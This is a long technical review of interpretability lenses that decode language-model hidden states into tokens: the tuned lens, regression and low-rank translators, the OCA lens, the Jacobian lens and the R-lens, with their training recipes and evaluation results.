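Belrose and colleagues evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens per model that the translators were not trained on. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, which was trained on the same data as Pythia. It also did better on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT.

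On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also had far less bias than the logit lens. Both lenses kept the model's last layer in this comparison. Keeping it was nostalgebraist's own partial fix for the logit lens, which raises the question of whether the translator merely does the same job.

In an experiment on BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, both with and without the last layer. This suggests that using trained translators is compatible with leaving out the last layer. The test text came from the Pile, a mostly English collection, because BLOOM's own validation data was not public. The result may therefore not show how well the translators work on BLOOM's other languages.

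Lombardo and colleagues measured the share of positions where each lens ranked the final prediction first in newer models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. For the tuned lens, this share rose to about 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers and to about 56% in the long middle phase. For the logit lens, it was about 1% in the first phase, 3 to 10% in the middle and 30 to 50% in the last.

These results show that an affine map can recover much of the model's output from an early layer, but not whether the model uses the same directions to produce that output. Belrose and colleagues tested that separately by ablation.

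### Using a translator on another layer or model

If directions drift gradually, a translator trained on one layer should still work fairly well on the next. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each translator to every other layer. They define the transfer penalty as the resulting increase in loss:

penalty(l → m) = loss of translator l on layer m − loss of translator l on layer l

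The penalties were generally low, especially between nearby layers. They also tended to be lower for pairs of layers with higher covariance similarity, the measure described earlier. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the penalty always fell as similarity rose. This supports the view that translators correct for drift. But both measures also depend on the distance between the layers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a change in covariance causes the penalty.

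The penalty was larger for moving a translator from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them than for moving one the other way. This may be because a translator trained with the outliers uses their large values as a kind of constant, which is missing at the new layer. Training without the outliers puts little pressure on a translator to change those coordinates, so it would mostly pass the large values on to the head.

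Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own head and compared the result with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on Anthropic's Helpful Harmless conversations. On RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with LLaMA's translators.

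That worst case is not negligible compared with the median of 0.40 bits per byte that *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence* found between a model and its fine-tuned version. Still, the copied lens did much better than the logit lens, and researchers can often avoid training a new lens for each fine-tuned model.

### Regression onto the final hidden state

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a cheaper map. They fit a matrix A by linear regression so that it turns the hidden state at layer l into the final hidden state h_L for the same position:

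A = the matrix that minimises the sum of ‖A h_l − h_L‖² over the training examples

There is no separate offset, but some coordinates of a hidden state barely vary, and the matrix can use them as one.

The regression differs from the tuned lens mainly in its training objective. Its squared error treats a mistake of a given size as equally bad in every coordinate, even one the head ignores. The tuned lens's KL loss penalises only mistakes that change the token probabilities. An outlier dimension can therefore strongly influence the regression while hardly affecting the prediction. However, the regression needs much less compute. Yom Din and colleagues fitted theirs using the hidden state at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences.

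The maps were tested on 3,000 other sentences. Precision@k is the share of cases in which the top token from the mapped state is among the model's k most likely tokens. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, Precision@1 was 28 to 45% and Precision@10 was 62 to 82%. Up to layer 44, Precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the logit lens, which reads the unmapped state.

The gain was larger in BERT. In the first ten layers, the precision of the unmapped readings was close to zero for every k tested, compared with 8 to 52% for the mapped ones. In one test sentence, BERT's final guess for the masked word after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" was "september". At layer 12, the top guess was "cyclist" without the map and "2009" with it.

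Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether BERT's top five tokens at each layer made grammatical sense in 50 sentences. With the map, 85.4% did, compared with 52.8% without it. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on agreement with the final output.

The maps also worked on kinds of text they weren't trained on. For GPT-2, maps trained on Wikipedia and tested on news, or the reverse, had a Precision@1 5.5 to 8% lower than maps trained on the matching text. For BERT, Precision@1 hardly changed.

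The map does well even though it receives only one position, while later layers can bring in information from all earlier positions. Another of their experiments offers a partial explanation. They replaced one type of component at a time in the later layers of GPT-2 with linear maps and left the rest in place. Replacing attention reduced precision less than replacing the feedforward networks or the normalisation. They tentatively suggest that the model often finishes gathering context in its early layers.

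Neither Yom Din and colleagues nor Belrose and colleagues compared the two methods directly, and both left this to future work.

### Translators with fewer parameters

The number of parameters in a full translator grows with the square of the model's width. For Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, a full set of translators needs 5.4 billion parameters. Several researchers have therefore replaced the large matrix with the product of two narrow ones. This product has low rank, meaning it reduces the hidden state to r numbers and then expands them back to full width.

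Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, applied this idea to the regression method, with r equal to 1% of the width. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, each hidden state of 3,072 numbers passed through a bottleneck of 30. The maps, which also included a normalisation step, had less than 3% as many parameters as full maps. They predicted the output better than the logit lens in at least the first half of GPT-2 XL, Phi-3-mini and Llama 2 7B, but worse in the late layers. They were less accurate than the full maps throughout.

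The late failure makes sense because a late hidden state is already close to the final one. Copying it works well, while squeezing it through 30 numbers discards most of its detail. Newer designs keep the copy and use the narrow matrices only for the correction:

h_l + B A h_l

In *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) trained such translators on OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They set r to 1/32 of the width, which reduces the translators for a 32-billion-parameter model from 1.68 billion parameters to 105 million. At each layer, the KL divergence of the low-rank lens differed from that of the full tuned lens by 0.12 to 0.15 on average. The differences are absolute, so the average doesn't show which lens did better at a given layer.

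They also applied lenses trained on base models to instruction-tuned versions with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with a full lens trained on the tuned version, the average difference in KL divergence was 0.06 to 0.13 for a transferred full lens and 0.16 to 0.28 for a transferred low-rank one. The transfer that worked for Vicuna also works for these larger and newer models, though less well with low-rank lenses.

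Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tested more ranks on the smallest GPT-2, which has hidden states of 768 numbers. They trained each lens for 1,000 steps. The results are averages over its 12 layers, with KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Rank of the correction | Matrix parameters, relative to full | KL from the model's output | Same top token as the full lens |
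|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57% |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 | 66% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70% |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 | 75% |
| 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79% |
| Full | 100% | 0.543 | – |

They recommend a rank of 64, since raising the rank further brings smaller gains. The rank-64 lens differs most from the full lens in the early layers. At layer 0, the two agreed on the top token only 57% of the time, compared with 89% at the final layer.

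The rank-384 lens and the full lens predict the output equally well, yet their top tokens differ at about a fifth of positions. A single top token from any trained lens, particularly at an early layer, may therefore depend on which of two equally good lenses the researcher trained.

### Are the corrections themselves low-rank?

Trimigno and colleagues justify their design by analysing the matrices of full tuned lenses. In the OLMo models, the effective rank was below 3% of the width, so they conclude that the corrections are intrinsically low-rank. But the participation ratio, another measure of dimension in the same analysis, was around half the width, so the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

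Pettyjohn and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the smallest GPT-2. The best rank-64 approximation of the full correction kept only 59% of the sum of its squared entries. Cutting the trained matrix to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%, but a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens.

Low-rank training therefore finds a different matrix that works almost as well. Many matrices can work because a translator has to be right only for the hidden states the model produces, and only about differences that affect the head's output.

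I think this also weakens some conclusions about the model that rest on the matrices alone. For example, Lombardo and colleagues use the main directions of their learned matrices to trace where each layer holds its predictive information, but those directions may partly depend on the training method. They found a similar pattern in all eight of their models, but they trained every lens with the same settings, so the similarity doesn't rule out an effect of the training method.

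### Training lenses on current models

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning matches their internal reasoning, still uses the original recipe of 250 training steps, applying it to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. It then uses the lenses to look for an intermediate concept in two-step questions. It counts the concept as present if the concept's first token is among the lens's top 100 tokens at any layer, at either of two chosen positions.

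But 250 steps may be too few. When Pettyjohn and colleagues ran tests on the smallest GPT-2, the KL divergence at step 250 was still 12 to 35% higher than at step 1,000. They used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule from Belrose and colleagues, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the latter's training. Still, a high KL divergence can reflect unfinished training as well as missing information. Lombardo and colleagues trained for 500 steps, which took from a few hours for the smallest models to about four days for the 32-billion-parameter ones on two L40S GPUs.

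Memory is another obstacle, because the KL loss requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position and for every lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried comparing only the model's 512 most likely tokens. On the smallest GPT-2, with rank-64 translators, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 GB. The KL divergence rose only slightly at the final layer, from 0.043 to 0.050 nats, but it rose from 1.02 to 1.63 nats in the first four layers.

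The shortcut rescales both distributions to cover only the selected tokens, so the loss doesn't penalize the lens for giving high probabilities to other tokens. A second version adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the loss is correct on average. With 256 top tokens and 256 sampled ones, this version needed 8.2 GB, and its early-layer figure was 1.06, close to that of the full loss.

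With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses on Llama 3.3 70B. Six lenses per layer read the outputs of attention and the feedforward network as well as the residual stream, and two more read the input and the final normalisation. The lenses have 509 million parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as an ordinary full-rank set. Training took about 360 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs, or the equivalent spread over many machines. They couldn't train a full-rank lens for a model of that size as a comparison, so the evidence that low rank does little harm comes from smaller models.

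### When training doesn't help

Some simplified translators cannot correct the main errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. It uses a diagonal translator, which only scales each coordinate separately, trained on about 8,176 hidden states per layer. With this translator, the correct answer appeared among the top ten tokens slightly less often than with the logit lens on most of the six models tested.

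I think a failure with this diagonal lens is weaker negative evidence than a failure with one that can rotate, although the paper argues the opposite. In the three-word model, scaling can't turn (2, 0) into (0, 2), because zero times any factor is still zero. If the later layers rotate the information, a diagonal lens will miss it even when it is there. A failure would be more informative if a full translator also failed.

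A full translator can also do badly on inputs for which the model's output is a poor target. *LatentLens* (2026) tested tuned lenses at image positions in four language models connected to image encoders and counted the interpretable readings. The best result was a gain of 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens, and the other three models did worse. In OLMo with the CLIP image encoder, the tuned lens helped in early layers but lowered the share of interpretable readings by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

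A likely reason is that developers usually train such models to predict text, not what follows each image patch. The final distribution at an image position may therefore mean very little, and a translator trained to match it can make an interpretable hidden state less interpretable.

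## Can the correction be computed from the model's own later layers?

The tuned lens learns its correction by matching the model's output. But the model's later layers already correct every middle state by turning it into one that the head can score. The logit lens sets these layers' updates to zero, but some of them can be kept. nostalgebraist kept the update from the last layer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, kept the updates from the feedforward networks and replaced those from attention with constants. Gurnee and colleagues replaced all the later layers with a single matrix, their average derivative.

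### Keeping the last layer

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT*, reporting that a new version of the decoder helped dramatically with some of the models he had tried, which had 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With the last layer kept, the formula is:

last-layer lens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

In the three-word model, this repairs the reading if the last layer subtracts the constant (3, 0). If an earlier layer subtracts it, the lens still gives "cat".

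Keeping the last layer makes sense because the covariance of the hidden states often changes sharply there. But like the head, the last layer received only states from the layer before it during training, so it never learned to process a state from layer 5. This may be why the method only partly worked on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

### Keeping the feedforward networks

Li and Janson began with a general question about ablation: if a researcher removes a component's output, what should replace it? A replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about the text, and it may also insert false information, or a value that later layers never met in training. To measure only the first kind of damage, they use the constant that does the least harm:

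a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the original output

They compared this constant with other replacements in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median attention head or feedforward network, the best constant raised the loss 11% as much as zero did and 33% as much as the component's average output did. Most of the damage from zeroing a component therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement, which supports Belrose and colleagues' objection to setting later updates to zero.

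Their Optimal Constant Attention lens (OCA lens) applies this idea to the last position of a prompt. For each layer k after l, it replaces the attention output with a learned constant a_k and runs the feedforward network as usual:

m_k = h_(k−1) + a_k

h_k = m_k + feedforward_k(m_k)

The head then decodes the result. Li and Janson train the constants for each starting layer together to match the reading to the model's final output as closely as possible. In the largest GPT-2, a lens needs at most 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 numbers, compared with 2.6 million for a translator.

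With the attention outputs fixed, no information from earlier positions can reach the last position after layer l. A translator has the same restriction, so both lenses test whether the state already contains the context that the prediction requires. Unlike a translator, the OCA lens can also reproduce non-affine computations, because it runs the later feedforward networks themselves.

On the largest GPT-2, the OCA lens had a significantly lower loss than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. This suggests that attention in the last 13 or so layers adds very little to the prediction at the final position. The remaining feedforward networks may still have to compute the answer, so it isn't necessarily present at layer 35.

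Li and Janson also removed directions from the hidden state and compared the change in each lens's reading with the change in the model's output. The two changes matched better for the OCA lens at all layers, in both size and direction. This is partly expected, since the OCA lens runs much of the model itself.

A third test used 15 text-classification datasets, with 2,000 samples from each. Earlier work had found that a middle layer can classify more accurately than the final output, especially when the prompt contains wrongly labelled examples that the later layers imitate. Li and Janson measured this gain as the best layer's accuracy minus the output's accuracy. The gain was larger with the OCA lens than with the tuned lens on 12 of the 15 datasets when the examples were correct, and on 11 when they were wrong. When the examples were wrong, the gain for classifying Wikipedia articles by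 topic was 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and 19.2 with the tuned lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of a late hidden state changes when one slightly changes coordinate j of h_l. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices:

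J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the residual stream, the final state at a single position is h_l plus all the later updates, so its derivative with respect to h_l is the identity plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens keeps only the identity, while the J-lens also includes how later layers respond, on average, to changes in h_l.

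In the three-word model, if the later layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn, J_l is that rotation. It turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the J-lens correctly gives "dog". If the later layers subtract (3, 0), J_l is the identity, because subtracting a constant doesn't change any derivative. The J-lens then gives "cat" for (3, 1), as the logit lens does. Because the J-lens has no offset, it can correct for drifting directions but not for a constant that later layers add or remove.

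The J-lens also differs from the tuned lens in measuring what causes the output rather than what correlates with it. Suppose that a third coordinate is large whenever the model is about to output "dog", but that neither the later layers nor the head uses it. A tuned lens would learn to predict "dog" from this coordinate. The J-lens would give it no weight, because changing it wouldn't affect the output (leaving normalisation aside). This difference shows up in tests on intermediate concepts.

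Each token has its own direction under the J-lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes this direction as

d_l(w) = J_lᵀ Γ u_w

where u_w is the token's direction in the unembedding matrix and Γ holds the learned factors of the final normalisation. The dot product of d_l(w) and h_l determines the token's rank. A researcher interested in one word can therefore measure it at every layer and position without decoding the whole vocabulary.

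### Computing the matrix

The calculation uses backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store its hidden states.
2. Choose one coordinate of the late hidden state, and set its gradient to 1 at every position and all other gradients to 0.
3. Backpropagate to every layer and average the result over positions. This gives one row of each layer's matrix.
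4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over all prompts.

A hidden state can't affect earlier positions in these models, so the calculation includes only the same and later positions. As *REVEAL* (2026) describes, the published code sums over these positions instead of averaging. For a sequence of 128 tokens, the result is 64.5 times the average over all pairs of positions, but the normalisation in the head removes this factor.

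Each prompt requires one backward pass per coordinate of the hidden state, although many can run in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which would require about 5.1 million backward passes for a model with hidden states of 5,120 numbers. The same passes cover all layers, and they only have to be run once per model.

Fewer sequences may be enough. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and found that with 10, the J-lens already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. More data brought only modest gains. They tested for known intermediate concepts, not for agreement with the output. Computing the J-lens from 10 sequences on the same model takes 51,200 backward passes over a total of about 6.6 million tokens. The original training recipe for the tuned lens runs the model forward on about 66 million tokens.

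*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates J_l with less compute by starting each backward pass from a random vector c instead of a single coordinate. Each pass returns J_lᵀ c, and the outer product of this result with c averages to J_lᵀ over many random vectors. Researchers can choose how many passes to run, but fewer passes make the estimate noisier.

Some applications don't need the full matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses only the product of a Jacobian and a given vector, which it computes with a small, fixed number of passes, however wide the model is.

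### Why average over prompts?

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both how the model generally uses a direction and what it happens to do with that direction in that text. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general use, because they are looking for concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps the effects that recur and cancels many of the others.

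For example, suppose a later layer in the three-word model multiplies two coordinates, x and y, and adds the product to the score for "dog". The effect of x on "dog" is then y. If y is 2 in half of all texts and −2 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though x strongly affects the output in every text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate the strength of a direction v under the lens into three factors:

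‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the direction's effect on the late hidden states. The second, ρ_τ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how consistent the effect is across later positions in the same text. The third, ρ_c, measures how consistent it is across texts. For example, if a direction changes the late state by (1, 0) in half the texts and by (0, 1) in the others, the average change is (0.5, 0.5). The effect has length 1 in every text, but the average has length 0.71, so ρ_c is 0.71.

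The formula follows from the definitions, but it doesn't show which factors matter in a trained model. To test this, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables differed in how long they kept their values, and the lens's strongest directions matched them in the predicted order in every training run. In another experiment, the variables differed in how quickly they cycled through their values. The order was as predicted in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer. The results for consistency across texts were noisier, but the order was again as predicted.

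These experiments by Ostrow and colleagues used only toy tasks. They also found, in four open language models, that the average Jacobian can look quite different from the individual Jacobians. The average may therefore describe a tendency across many texts but not what the model does in any one of them.

The averaging makes the lens less accurate for words with several meanings. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) applied the J-lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. At the position of a country's name, the lens ranked that country first or second from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the ordinary words in their antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at those words' own positions. Words with more senses in the dictionary they used (24 for "flat", one for "decorative") tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that words with many senses have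 no consistent effect until the context settles their meaning, at around layer 16.

Averaging over fewer kinds of text gives a more specific matrix. Before the J-lens, Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to study single relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. As Gurnee and colleagues describe it, the resulting map turns the hidden state for "Miles Davis" into one for "trumpet". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability* explains that a relation's matrix is the mean of the Jacobians from several examples of it. A matrix for instruments can capture effects that would cancel in an average over all kinds of text, but the researcher has to choose the relation in advance. The J-lens uses the same matrix at a given layer for every question, with the model's output in place of the relation's answer.

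### Why count later positions?

A model may compute something at one position for use at another. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model can work out "Texas" at the word "Dallas", before it has to give the answer. Zahedi and colleagues tested questions of this kind on Gemma-3-4B. They could read the state or country at the city's name as early as layer 7, and replacing it there could change the answer in 92 to 98% of cases. A lens that measured only the effect on the word after "Dallas" would miss this use.

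However, the effect at the same position still matters a great deal. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

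They then built J-lenses from different subsets of these pairs, all using the same 200 examples. They counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, with each layer at each position counting once. The figures below are average counts per prompt:

| Pairs of positions used | All six tasks | Two-step questions | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
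| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

On two-step questions, leaving out later positions reduced the count by a fifth, while leaving out the same position made almost no difference. On arithmetic, leaving out the same position halved the count, and later positions seemed to add nothing. So whether later positions matter depends on where the model uses the concept. The results come from a single model, and a higher count means that a concept appears more widely, though some of those appearances may be wrong.

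Yan and colleagues recommend using only the strongest 10 to 20% of pairs because they think the rest mainly add noise. This improved the overall count by about 18%, but it didn't improve the count for two-step questions.

The ordinary J-lens gives all later positions equal weight, which favours information that stays the same for many tokens, such as the topic of a document. Ostrow and colleagues propose ω-J-lenses, which instead weight the positions by a wave of frequency ω, so a researcher can look for effects that change at a particular rate. A high frequency might pick out grammatical information, which changes from word to word. In the toy models, changing ω selected the expected variables, but Ostrow and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on a full language model.

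### Other choices in the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues compared several versions of the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences were mostly small:

- Target layer. The derivative can end at the final layer or the one before it. They normally stop one layer early, because including the last layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings.
- Attention. A change in h_l can alter both the information that attention moves and the positions it takes it from. Holding the attention pattern fixed leaves only the first effect. This version sometimes found directions whose removal changed the output more.
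- Positions. One version counts only the same position, which makes it more like the logit lens, and another counts only later ones.
- Averaging. They tried the mean and the median for each entry of the matrix, and also tried leaving out prompts or positions with unusually large values. The mean, with the derivative stopping one layer early, was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.

Unlike nostalgebraist, who kept only the last layer, Gurnee and colleagues leave it out. They suggest that it mainly adjusts next-token probabilities and contains less information about meaning. If so, it makes sense to keep the last layer when predicting the output and to leave it out when looking for concepts.

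Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence may matter more on a small model than on a large one. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from doing so, but *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank for the target word in early layers from 8,320 to 408. One possible reason is the very large hidden-state values that often occur at the start of a text. Even so, the J-lens did much worse than the logit lens on GPT-2.

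### Is the J-lens a regression in disguise?

The J-lens matrix resembles the one that Yom Din and colleagues fitted by regression, since both map a middle state to a late one. Yan and colleagues show when the two approaches agree. If y is the average of the final states at the same and later positions, the best linear prediction of y from h_l has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h_l) Cov(h_l)⁻¹

If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, W* equals the average Jacobian by Stein's lemma, even when the later layers are nonlinear.

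Whether the average derivative equals the regression slope depends on the distribution of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number x, and the later layers turn it into x³, which has the derivative 3x². If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If x is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1, because x³ equals x.

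Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, partly because of their outlier dimensions. Yan and colleagues' error estimate covers both the error from this mismatch and the error that any linear map makes when the later layers are not linear. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger for layers further from the output. This is one explanation for the J-lens's poor readings in roughly the first third of a model. It doesn't establish that those layers contain words the lens misses, because a poor approximation would produce bad readings even if they didn't.

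### Changing the derivative: the R-lens

The R-lens is an attempt to read those early layers. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* proposes computing the same average as the J-lens but with different backpropagation rules, which leave the model's outputs and hidden states unchanged.

A derivative predicts the effect of a small change, but the J-lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state. This is a problem because each layer normalises its input. Doubling h_l therefore doesn't change the next layer's update, and the derivative of that update in the direction of h_l is zero. If only one layer remained, and the derivative came from the same prompt as the state, J_l h_l would equal h_l. The J-lens would then give the same reading as the logit lens, however large that layer's update was. Averaging the derivative over other prompts prevents this exact cancellation.

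The R-lens adopts three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs:

- Normalisation. The backward pass treats the number by which the model divides the vector as a constant. The update then no longer has a zero derivative in the direction of h_l.
- Activation function. Many feedforward networks use the function z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the function is 1.76, but its derivative multiplied by z is 2.18. Treating the sigmoid as a constant gives 1.76.
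- Products. These networks also multiply pairs of numbers. For 2 × 3, the derivatives are 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its own input gives a total of 12, twice the actual product. The R-lens halves both derivatives, which gives 6.

For each of these operations, the modified derivative multiplied by the input gives the actual output. But the resulting matrix no longer measures the effect of a small change, so the R-lens has a weaker claim to measuring causes than the J-lens does. Experiments are needed to test whether its directions affect what the model does.

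The developers tested the R-lens on Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. According to the accompanying data, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, they fitted matched pairs of lenses for eight models, each with 25 prompts. They checked how often a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its feedforward networks for each token). Its advantage was greatest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model.

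Some of the differences were large. At the word "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens gave "basketball" from layer 4 onward, and the J-lens only from layer 20. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens did not give it there at any layer.

The comparison on DeepSeek may favour the R-lens. For that model and one other mixture-of-experts model, the developers tried several additional settings and kept the one with the best readings. If they chose it using the same questions as in the comparison, part of the R-lens's advantage there may come from that choice. But the choice can't explain the gains on the ordinary models, where they used only the three standard rules.

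The developers conclude that early layers contain concepts that the model can put into words. To test whether the model uses these concepts, they removed the directions for the intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens's directions than when they removed those from the J-lens or the logit lens. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when they removed the directions only in the first half of the layers.

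At the word "sushi", the R-lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, possibly because its matrix includes the average effect of all the later layers. Some of those layers may retrieve "Japan" when the hidden state contains "sushi", so the lens could read "Japan" from a state that contains little more than the word "sushi". Removing the direction for "Japan" might still reduce accuracy, because it would remove the part of "sushi" that those layers use to retrieve the country. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on something in that direction, but not that it has already computed "Japan" by layer 2.

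## Does the lens that best predicts the output also best describe the layer?

It did not when Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best but found the fewest intermediate concepts. The J-lens found the most and predicted the output worst. Three years earlier, Belrose and colleagues had reported experiments that favoured the tuned lens. The two results are compatible, because the teams used different tests:

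- Agreement with the output: how close the lens's token probabilities come to the model's final ones.
- Recovery of an intermediate concept: whether the lens shows a concept that the model needs on the way to its answer.
- Causal effect: how the output changes when a researcher removes or swaps a direction that the lens uses.

Gurnee and colleagues measure recovery with pass@k, the share of known concepts that appear among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. If "Mars" ranks third at its best layer, it counts as recovered only when k is at least 3. To get a single score, they take the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

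### The 2023 case for the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that strongly affect the tuned lens's output also strongly affect the model's output, and whether changing them shifts both outputs in the same way.

For the first test, they developed causal basis extraction:

1. Collect hidden states from one layer. They used a sample of 131,072 tokens.
2. Erase a direction v by setting every state's value along v to the average value, and measure how much the lens's reading changes: influence(v) = average KL(reading before ‖ reading after).
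3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to all those already found.
5. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, at every position at once. Then run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence between the original and the new output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly, which would have suggested that the lens relied on features the model ignores. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

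However, a high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any reasonable lens would show some correlation. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and erasing a high-variance direction removes more information from anything that reads the state.

The second test, on Pythia 160M, measured stimulus-response alignment. At each layer, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced the hidden state's values along them with values from a different text. The stimulus is the change in the lens's prediction, and the response is the change in the model's output. Both are lists of changes in log-probability, one for each token. The alignment is the cosine similarity between the two lists, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigned higher probability.

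For example, with three equally weighted tokens, the replacement might halve the lens's probability for "cat", double it for "car" and leave it unchanged for "dog". If the model's probability for "cat" falls to a quarter and that for "car" quadruples, the alignment is 1, because it depends only on the direction of the change. If the model's probability instead halves for "cat" and doubles for "dog", the alignment is 0.5.

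Alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

But a lens can pass both tests and still give the wrong word for what a layer contains. Suppose a middle layer represents "France", later layers turn this into "Paris", and the tuned lens already predicts "Paris" at the middle layer. Erasing the direction for "France" removes "Paris" from both the lens's prediction and the model's output. The lens depends on the right direction and responds in the right way, but it labels that direction with a word the model has not yet computed.

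### The 2026 comparison

Gurnee and colleagues tested the words each lens produces, using six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts: two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. Each concept was a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt.

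The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. At the positions tested in those two sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well mostly shows punctuation.

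The test's design partly explains this ranking. The concept is never the predicted output, so a lens that ranks the output first at every layer has to rank the concept lower. Pass@k also doesn't penalise a lens for the wrong words it shows alongside the right one.

For the causal test, Gurnee and colleagues set the hidden state's component along the concept's direction to zero. On two-step questions, this changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, when the direction came from the J-lens as when it came from the logit lens or the tuned lens.

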